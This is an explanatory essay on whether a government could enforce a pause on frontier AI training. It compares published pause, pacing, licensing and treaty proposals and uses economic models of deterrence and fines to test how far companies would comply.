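# Whether corporate compliance can enforce a pause on frontier AI development

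## What a pause would ask of an AI company

A pause on frontier AI development is a temporary stop to training AI models beyond a stated limit, or to using such models internally or publicly. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability yet reached, and the companies that train them are frontier developers. People dispute both whether a pause would be wise and whether a government could enforce one. Enforcement depends on whether the companies would obey, whether anyone would notice if they did not, and whether the government would then act.

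The terms "pause", "moratorium", "licensing" and "pacing" have different meanings. A moratorium is a pause that the law imposes on everyone it covers, so a company that stops voluntarily has paused but is not under a moratorium. Licensing forbids an activity unless an authority has approved it beforehand, as with running a nuclear power station. Pacing uses rules such as waiting periods or capability limits to slow development without stopping it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level appear in a jurisdiction.

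People who share the same worries about AI disagree over whether to pause its development or pace it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He does want Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a newly trained model may help build the next one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland replied that it would be better to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China.

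The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" (quoted in Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*). Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the outset, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the number passed 30,000 within six months. No company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023)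 that he had not expected it to stop the companies, whose executives he described as being in a "race to the bottom".

### The companies at the frontier

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that only five to ten firms in the United States could receive such an order, because a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in front, with Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) close behind. Their ranking changes quickly. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (reposted by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei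 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

A regulator overseeing ten firms can write to each firm's general counsel and send inspectors to its offices, which no tax authority can do for every taxpayer. Brookings argued that there would be no easy way even to list the companies and universities covered by the moratorium proposed in the 2023 letter. That objection is fair for a rule covering everyone who trains large models, but much weaker for a rule limited to the largest training runs, which is what the Future of Life Institute said it had in mind.

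The small number of leading developers also has a drawback. If four stop and a fifth carries on, the frontier still moves, and the four lose customers to the fifth. Each company therefore has a strong reason to watch the others before deciding what to do.

### Where a stop could fall

Frontier model development starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, mostly by predicting what comes next. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that this is the longest and most expensive stage. It gives the model its general abilities. A single run uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Halting a run is technically easy because engineers can save a copy of the half-trained model, end the job, and resume it later from the same point.

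Staff keep working during a pause. When Anthropic postponed a pretraining run from November 2026 to January, dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to working on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were to follow, UA.News reports. Smaller experiments continued. Anyone drafting a pause rule has to decide whether to allow them, because researchers use small runs to learn how to do large ones better. A company barred from pretraining can still improve its methods during a pause and so make up some of the lost time.

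After pretraining, a model goes through many further rounds of training. Engineers show it examples of good answers and set it tasks, such as writing a program that works, and reinforce whatever succeeds. A ban on this training is harder to write than a ban on pretraining, because the same techniques teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a company under a pause would presumably still need to repair faults in the models its customers already use. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that capability comes increasingly from the software around a model and the computing power spent on running it, and a limit on training would restrict neither.

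Next, the company's own employees use the model, often before any customer sees it. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems. This stage matters most to people who fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human involvement. To comply with a stop on internal use, staff would go back to an older model for the forbidden work, and nobody outside the company would see any difference. Anthropic already keeps new frontier models out of AI development for 14 days after training, with an exemption for safety work. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic alone decides which work is exempt.

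The last stage is release, when the company offers the model to the public through an app or to businesses that build it into their own products. A stop here is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. It is also the least complete, because the model already exists, so employees can keep using it and a thief can steal it. A halt to pretraining is much harder for outsiders to see. Tech Trenches notes about Anthropic's delay that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see the day training starts.

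### Chips and contracts

The largest expense is compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Anthropic's accounts show this cost in detail because in November 2026 it became the first standalone frontier developer (one that is not part of a larger group) to sell shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use, which a pause would restrict.

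Anthropic would still have to pay most of its bills during a pause. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* puts its contractual obligations at $895.4 billion as of early November. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* describes an earlier draft of the prospectus with a smaller total, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, regardless of use, and Tom's Hardware found that it could leave either contract only if the supplier seriously breached it. Either side can end the SpaceXAI contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Renting chips would still be legal under a government order to stop training, so Anthropic would probably struggle to argue that the order had released it from its debts.

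But the chips need not sit idle. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and says that its customers want more than it can supply. During a short halt to pretraining, it could use spare chips to serve paying customers, and might even earn more for a while. The damage would come later, as its models aged. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. They would leave for a rival with a newer model, but there would be no such rival if every company obeyed the moratorium, at least among those it covered. A developer could therefore lose fairly little or a large part of its business over the same six months, depending on who else stopped.

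### Three ways a rule can bind

Suppose Congress has banned, for six months, any training run that uses more than 10^26 operations (elementary calculations by a chip). Lawyers call such a figure a compute threshold. A hypothetical developer, Larch, is three weeks into a three-month run that will go well past the threshold, on 100,000 chips that it rents in a single data centre. An agency orders Larch to halt the run by Friday.

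Larch may save its model and end the training run when it receives the order, even though the agency never inspects the company. This is willing compliance, which means obeying for reasons other than the expected penalty. The directors may think the law is right, obey lawful orders out of habit, fear for the company's reputation, or expect their best researchers to resign if training continues. They may also stop because two competitors have received the same order and appear to have stopped. Stopping for this last reason is conditional compliance, and it lasts only as long as the competitors appear to comply.

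Now suppose that Larch's directors think the law is foolish and want to finish the run. They estimate that finishing is worth $4 billion and that the fine would be $15 billion. They put the chance that anyone finds out at 50%, and the chance that the government then imposes the fine at 40%. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 × $15 billion, or $3 billion, so Larch carries on. If the directors were certain that the government would impose the fine if it found out, the expected penalty would be $7.5 billion, and they would stop. Deterrence therefore fails if detection is unlikely, or if detection is likely but the directors expect ministers or courts to let the matter drop.

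The agency's remaining option is to bypass Larch and order the data centre's owner to cut off the chips. Blocking the run this way doesn't require the developer's agreement, but the agency must know which machines to switch off, and the owner must obey. The owner may have interests of its own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, hold shares in it and also develop competing models, so a cloud company might be happy to cut off a rival. Google trains its own models on chips it designs, in its own data centres, so to block Google an agency would have to go to the firms that make the chips or supply the electricity.

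A real pause order would rest on some mixture of willing compliance, deterrence and blocking. The proportions matter a great deal because the first requires almost nothing of a government, while the other two require it to see what is happening and be ready to act against some of the most valuable companies in the world.

### Would they obey?

One view is that large companies would mostly obey a clear law without much enforcement. They have lawyers whose job is to keep them within the law, auditors who check their books, and investors who dislike legal trouble. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists ten people at two outside law firms, and four at Anthropic, as recipients of copies. Such a company also has large assets that a court can reach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. A frontier training run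 involves many employees and several suppliers, any of whom might disclose it, and a listed company that misled its shareholders about a run would also risk a securities case. Even Tech Trenches, who distrusts nearly everything about Anthropic's delay, accepts that some date did move, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Ball and Ramakrishnan make a general version of this argument when they write that American law has regulated corporate entities for centuries, "often with considerable success". But they were arguing about which companies a statute should cover, and most of the rules behind that record governed how firms conducted their business, whereas a pause would require AI companies to stop the part of their business that their future sales depend on.

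The opposing view is that companies will obey such a costly rule only while they agree with it. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors, and that it will not slow down alone. That reading is too strong for short stops, as the company's six-week delay shows. A company that disagreed with the order could also resist without openly defying it. It could go to court, lobby for an exemption, or split a forbidden run into parts that each fell under the limit. Brookings expected an immediate legal challenge to a moratorium, and thought that a breach would be "nearly impossible to detect" without a whistleblower, so the government would have to rely on the companies' own reports.

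Anthropic's seven founders control a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most questions put to stockholders, although a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. Outside investors could not easily force the company to obey or resist a pause order, so much would depend on what a handful of people thought of it.

Both views predict that a company will follow a rule it asked for, so that kind of compliance does not favor either view. They differ about a company that opposes an order, would lose heavily by obeying it, and has a fair chance of getting away with disobeying. The first view predicts that the company will usually stop anyway, and the second predicts that it will look for a way to continue.

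## What has been proposed, and who would enforce it

The wording of a pause proposal partly determines how much the pause would depend on the companies' goodwill. A workable proposal has to state what triggers the halt, who must act, who checks compliance, what happens to a company that refuses, and what ends the halt. Most published proposals cover the trigger at length and refusal only briefly. Few would halt any development on the day they took effect. Most would require a halt only once a model met a set condition, such as failing a safety test.

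### When a model fails a test

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a halt that spreads from one developer to the rest. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping to design a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it and delay the training of similar models. It would also withhold the model from customers, restrict access to similar models already on sale, and stop publishing related research. The other developers would hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. They would resume only after the danger had been analysed, safeguards had been put in place, and the models had been shown to meet certain safety thresholds.

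A developer that expects to stop alone after a bad result has a reason to test gently or not at all. If its competitors have to stop too, it loses much less by testing honestly. But the competitors then lose business over a test on someone else's model, so they will want to argue that their own models are not similar. Alaga and Schuett do not define "similar" or say what result counts as failure. They want the threshold for failure to be very high, because the remedy is so intrusive, yet low enough to catch every dangerous model, and they admit that nobody knows how to balance the two.

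The paper describes four versions of the scheme, which differ in what would make a reluctant company pause. In the loosest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. The paper suggests that even a company that had never run the tests might feel that pressure if people knew its competitors had found something dangerous and stopped. In another version, developers agree in advance to pause under set conditions. If the agreement is a binding contract, a company that breaks it may be liable, though antitrust law limits what competitors can agree to.

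In the shared-auditor version, one outside organisation tests several developers' models, and the developers have all agreed to stop if any model fails. The auditor's contracts allow it to tell each developer about the others' failures, so no developer has to rely on a competitor's account of its own results. In the legal version, a statute requires developers to test and to pause, and a public authority can fine those that don't.

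Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that, without a law, nobody monitors or enforces compliance by default. They expect some companies to skip the tests, which can delay a release. Companies could set up a channel for whistleblowers, or give a third party the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. A company that grants such rights voluntarily can presumably withdraw them. Only a contract or a statute lets anyone hold a developer to its commitments if it changes its mind. Alaga and Schuett also cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that laboratories should pause on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but supporting a pause in a survey is much easier than stopping a training run.

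### Permission and the power to block

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposes that governments set safety standards for frontier models and require developers to register and report. It considers several ways to enforce the standards, including giving supervisory authorities new powers and requiring a licence.

Understaffing weakens a power to block more than it weakens licensing, because the developer can go ahead unless the authority acts in time, whereas under licensing the developer has to wait for approval. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), found this weakness in one framework for testing models before release. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, would have to evaluate each model but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could release the model anyway. The institute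 concluded that the testing requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. It also questioned the plan to create a private assessment industry, since there are only about five frontier laboratories and government assessors might be faster.

Amodei's own proposals grew stronger during 2026. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block a release, but only over those four dangers and with protections against political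 favouritism. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic published a regulatory framework alongside the essay and was prepared to back it with significant funding. In it, Anthropic also wanted developers to disclose results, risks and incidents continuously.

The power to block models covered only their release. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training". By 30 November, he wanted regulators to be able to halt training if a model posed an unacceptable risk.

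Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the five principles of the legislation Amodei outlined that day: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The law would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess a new model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its makers intended), monitoring and security each time they began to train it or use it internally, and report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run tests on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.

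Under the pacing principle, a regulator could also halt the training or deployment of any model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute. He leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency and suggests no values. If Congress enacted his outline as written, the law would establish who may order a halt but leave the agency to decide almost everything about when one is warranted.

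Diario TI and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* both summarise the five principles, but neither mentions a penalty for a company that trains in spite of a block. Amodei does want compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines, because a single company that refused could endanger the public. In passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from being sued for careless harm. Such lawsuits would do little to enforce a pause, because a company that ran a forbidden training job and hurt nobody would have no victim to compensate.

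Someone has to notice a forbidden training run before a regulator can block it. Amodei would give this work to the embedded evaluators, and in September he called them the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. He cites banking as a precedent, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, does similar work at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that a company can cooperate while the findings have little effect on its work, then restrict access once an audit would delay training. Another replied that bank examiners have access by statute and can arrive unannounced. A law like the one Amodei proposes would meet the objection if it gave AI evaluators the same rights.

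Mowshowitz agrees with much of the outline but doubts that the assessments and tests would constrain companies much. He notes that the main laboratories already test their models before release, so a duty to test changes little by itself. He can't see how to specify a risk report that would be hard for a company to game. If a company ignores the spirit of the exercise, he thinks outsiders can do no more than notice. This criticism applies most to the first of Amodei's requirements, the written assessment. It applies less to a regulator who can run the tests and then stop the model, provided the regulator has decided beforehand what result is bad enough.

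### Slowing down by rule

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking governments to prepare to slow frontier development in case that became necessary. It did not ask for an immediate halt, and people could sign it even if they believed it was too early to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes the argument that followed over when pacing would be prudent and whether preparing for it made sense.

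The statement did not set out a mechanism. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes one. A government would first specify the point at which automated AI research was likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research and towards making automation safer or spreading existing AI. A company that declined would presumably forgo a benefit without breaking any law. That is a weak penalty for a company with billions of dollars at stake in its next model, and Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. Much of what they recommend is preparation, such as giving the government a better view of automated research and developing technology that parties who distrust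 each other could use to verify an agreement.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want firmer rules. Their options for pacing American companies start with simple limits on how a company allocates its compute, followed by auditing, and then by rules based on the risk of particular work once competent institutions exist to apply them. They think the government could require pacing today "with essentially no further preparation", though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. Several readers replied that no existing law lets the government do this.

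One option would allow only AIs that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research and development. Amodei proposes a similar but much shorter wait of 60 to 90 days. It would apply only to a much more capable model, with an exception for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend it. A model that finished training on 1 January could start on its successor by 1 April at the latest under Amodei's rule, unless the agency extended the wait, and on 1 October under the nine-month rule. Anthropic's own voluntary wait would end on 15 January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

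Neither rule stops training. A developer can begin its next pretraining run whenever it likes, as long as its engineers use an older model to help them. The company gives up speed, which makes these rules easier to obey than a halt but also easier to break without being noticed. An enforcer would need records of the company's internal model use, so it would depend on the embedded evaluators or someone with equivalent access.

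Both rules also depend on when training ended, which a reader of the AI Futures post objected would be hard to determine. A company could start the waiting period after pretraining, keep improving the model during it, and end up with a model rather better than the original. A statute could restart the waiting period after any large improvement, but then somebody would have to measure improvement. The reader also worried that capabilities would build up during the nine months without feedback from real use on whether the models were aligned.

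### A limit measured in perplexity

A few hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They propose limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, set partly by a measure called perplexity. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. For the first limit, this would mainly mean showing that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

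Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Suppose that the next three tokens in the passage turn out to be ones to which the model had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiply these together, take the cube root, and the result is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. For a passage of *N* tokens, researchers usually give the logarithm:

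log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, and so on to the last. The three-token example comes to about 1.39. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. Developers try to lower this number in pretraining, and test it on text kept out of the training data.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave log-perplexity figures for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell from the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely tokens to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and the later model, which seems a small change for such a large gain in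 ability. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

Pachocki bases his argument for the measure on that ignorance. Tests of particular skills go out of date within a few years, and they can miss an ability that nobody thought to look for. Pachocki thinks that new abilities mostly come from better prediction, so a limit on prediction would cover them without anyone having to name them. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity much better than compute alone, because companies keep learning to get more from the same computing power. As methods improved, a compute limit would allow steadily better models, while a perplexity limit would still hold them to the same level of prediction.

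A perplexity cap would miss other kinds of progress. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, greatly increases what the model can do but doesn't change its perplexity. Mowshowitz finds little difference on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A cap a little below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed the advances made between them, most of which came from training after pretraining.

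Comparing companies is harder still, because the score depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into tokens. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Microsoft's AI chief has objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A regulator could choose a common test text and require access to every model. But a cap would give companies, which now compete for low scores, a reason to seek high ones. A developer might raise its score by leaving out some of the training data that most resembled the test, which would make the model somewhat worse in that field but perhaps not much worse elsewhere.

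Pachocki also warns that the lowest possible score is unknown. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable, and as models approach it, smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Whoever set successive limits would have to place them closer together without knowing the right spacing.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* repeats The Next Web's observation that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit belongs, who would verify it, or what would follow a breach. Their essay calls for "shared safety standards" and describes how far AI should exceed human intelligence as a question "that society must answer", but gives no agency, auditor or court a part in answering it. Pachocki is slightly more specific, as he wants developers to commit not to cross a common limit until their ability to understand and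 monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. That would give the halt an end, but he does not name anyone to check it either. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI's plan, as written, relies entirely on voluntary compliance, most of it conditional. Altman and Brockman complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards, and they say OpenAI's pause in September hurt its competitive position. They present publishing perplexity figures as a step towards a shared measure of progress, but self-reported scores on private code would do little to reassure a suspicious competitor.

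Amodei's outline includes a regulator, which OpenAI's lacks, but leaves the thresholds blank. A measure such as perplexity might help the regulator set them. Diario TI reports that Amodei has welcomed the measure as a step towards a common one. OpenAI would still leave decisions to agreement among developers, while Amodei wants a law because he thinks nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely.

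### Bans on building, and a treaty

Senator Bernie Sanders has backed two bills that would go further than either company. The one he wrote with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop the construction of AI data centres until national safeguards were in place. The other, with Representative Greg Casar, would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that supporters of either bill would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto.

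A ban on building new data centres would depend little on AI companies' good faith, because a large data centre takes a long time to build, needs a great deal of electricity, and is very hard to hide. But companies could keep using every chip already installed. Larch, the hypothetical developer three weeks into its forbidden training run, could finish it and start another. The ban would do almost nothing in the first six months, though it would slow frontier AI development over some years as companies ran short of capacity. Fist and colleagues cite broad bans on new data centres as an example of the poorly reasoned policy that a public backlash might produce.

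Casar's bill would directly ban what its supporters fear, AI "too powerful for humans to control". Someone would therefore have to decide that a model was going to meet that description before a company had finished making it. Amodei's capability thresholds and OpenAI's perplexity limits are attempts to draw the line earlier. A permanent ban would at least avoid one dispute, since no company could claim to have met the conditions for resuming.

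All these measures apply only in the United States. Lifland thinks that reaching very low risk would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without falling behind. The length of a company's halt would therefore depend on the Chinese government's decisions.

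He suggests a draft agreement from November 2025 as one model for the deal, which he calls Plan S. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the limit in the Larch example. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could go ahead under monitoring. States would also track AI chips, and anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of 2023, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If inspectors could check all this, a company would find it very hard to gather enough chips for a secret run.

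A cap on compute weakens as researchers find ways to get the same capabilities from less of it. The draft therefore also bans some research, including work that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. This is the most intrusive part of any of the proposals. Chips are physical objects made in a few factories, but a researcher can have a useful idea at home, so a government would have to watch people to enforce the ban.

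The draft is also the most explicit about what would happen if a state refused to comply. Members could impose trade restrictions and sanctions on that state and, if the threat were imminent, could seize chips or destroy AI facilities by military force. These measures are for use between states, so each government would still have to make its own companies obey. But with their chips monitored, it could rely much less on the companies' consent and much more on blocking violations. The agreement would last until AI development no longer posed the dangers that prompted it, which its drafters think could take decades.

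### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What triggers a halt | Who must act | Who checks | On refusal | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett: public pressure | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | Its developer, then others with similar models | Nobody by default | Bad publicity | Models meet safety thresholds |
| Alaga and Schuett: mutual agreement | The same | Developers in the agreement | Whoever the members appoint | Liability, if the contract is binding | The same |
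| Alaga and Schuett: shared auditor | Any member's model fails the auditor's tests | All the auditor's clients | The auditor | Liability, if the contract is binding | The same |
| Alaga and Schuett: legal duty | A model fails tests required by law | All developers under the law | A public authority | Fines and other penalties | The same |
| Licensing | Lack of a licence | The developer | The licensing authority | The authority's enforcement powers | The authority grants a licence |
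| Testing framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed | A planned release | The developer, which must wait for evaluation | CAISI | CAISI cannot block release | Evaluation finishes or the deadline passes |
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement | None: it asks for preparation | Governments | – | – | – |
| Fist and colleagues | Automated AI research passes a risk threshold | Companies, by moving resources | Government, with better reporting | Loss of incentives | Left open |
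| AI Futures Project: nine-month rule | An AI is less than nine months past training | Companies using AI for AI research | Auditors | Government enforcement | Nine months pass |
| Amodei, November: power to block | Unacceptable risk, or capability ahead of safety | Frontier companies | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Regulators block training, internal use or release | Safety catches up |
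| Amodei, November: waiting period | A much more capable model finishes training | Frontier companies | Embedded evaluators | Compulsory, but summaries mention no penalty | 60 to 90 days pass, unless an agency extends them |
| OpenAI | A model reaches a capability limit, measured partly by perplexity | Frontier developers | Nobody named | Nothing stated | Developers show sufficient safeguards |
| Plan S | Training above 10^24 operations, or banned research | States, which must bind their companies | Inspectors and chip monitoring | Sanctions, up to military force | Development can proceed safely |

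## Theory: when a company obeys a costly rule

Several of the proposals name no penalty for a company that refuses to stop, and those that do rarely give its size. Economists work out the size needed with a condition from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that weighs only money will obey a rule if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *G* is its gain from disobeying, *F* is the penalty, and *p* is the chance that it ends up paying. Larch, the hypothetical developer with a forbidden training run, was applying this condition when it weighed a 20% chance of a $15 billion fine against a run worth $4 billion.

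Becker pointed out that a government can raise either *p* or *F*, and that raising the fine usually costs it less than hiring more inspectors. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and judges or ministers may be reluctant to impose a very large fine, which lowers *p*.

### A fine measured in revenue

California's frontier AI law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). That is about $184 million a day, or $1 million in just under eight minutes.

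The EU's AI Act allows fines on makers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days' worth. The Act counts turnover from the preceding financial year, and *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion. The most Anthropic could owe in 2026 under the 3% limit is therefore $138 million. If the limit were based on a year of revenue at the third-quarter pace, it would be roughly $2 billion.

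| Penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to earn it, at its third-quarter 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| 3% of 2025 turnover | $138 million | 18 hours |
| 3% of a year's turnover at the third-quarter pace | $2.04 billion | 11 days |

The gain from disobeying is harder to estimate. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. That is at least $13.6 billion. A company that stopped for six months would keep much of it, because customers would go on using the older models. Suppose, for illustration, that the halt cost Anthropic a tenth of that, or $1.36 billion. Neither the $1 million penalty nor the $138 million one would deter it, even if payment were certain. The $2.04 billion fine would work only if the chance of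 paying exceeded two-thirds. At Larch's 20% chance of paying, the fine would have to be $6.8 billion, which is 37 days' revenue, or 10% of a year's.

This calculation leaves out a good deal, including Anthropic's fixed bills for compute. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases for the year to September 2027, slightly more than four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Since Anthropic owes this money either way, it should not affect the choice unless a halt reduced sales so much that the company had trouble paying. Its cash reserves make that unlikely in the first year.

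The sum also treats the company as one person with one aim. Shareholders pay the fine, but a few executives decide whether to risk it, and they may care about their own reputations or the danger the law is meant to prevent. The executives can only guess at *p*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This gives its directors a good answer to a shareholder who complains that they obeyed an expensive order, but it does not oblige them to obey an order they think mistaken.

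### Prices and sanctions

The economist and legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished prices from sanctions in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), and the distinction explains why small fines work so badly here. A price is what someone pays to do something permitted, while a sanction is a cost the law attaches to something forbidden. A driver who feeds a parking meter pays a price, and one whose car is towed for blocking a fire station suffers a sanction.

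Companies respond differently to prices and sanctions. If a government charged developers a fee for each additional 10^25 operations of training, each would train as much as it found worthwhile, and a higher fee would reduce training somewhat. If the government instead banned runs above 10^26 operations, developers would face no penalty up to that limit and a heavy one beyond it. Companies would cluster just below the limit, and doubling a sanction that already exceeded their gain would change very little. Cooter concluded that lawmakers should use prices when they can measure the harm, and sanctions when they know what conduct they want but cannot measure the harm of departing from it. Nobody can confidently estimate the harm from another month of frontier training, so a pause calls for a sanction, although it is difficult to decide where to set the limit.

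A frontier developer can treat a legal penalty of $1 million as the price of breaking a rule, and the penalty may even weaken the habit of obeying. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled at those six, and they did not fall when the centres dropped the fine. Parents are not corporations, but a board might well reason the same way about a penalty its company can earn back in minutes.

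A company under an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, cannot choose to pay a fine and continue. If it carries on, the judge can add a larger fine for every day of defiance, or jail the people responsible. A company that loses its licence loses future revenue. Anthropic would forgo about $5.5 billion for every 30 days it could not sell its models. Personal liability puts the penalty on individual executives. A company can often reimburse or insure an executive who is fined, but it cannot serve her prison sentence, and she receives only a small part of what the company gains from the forbidden training run.

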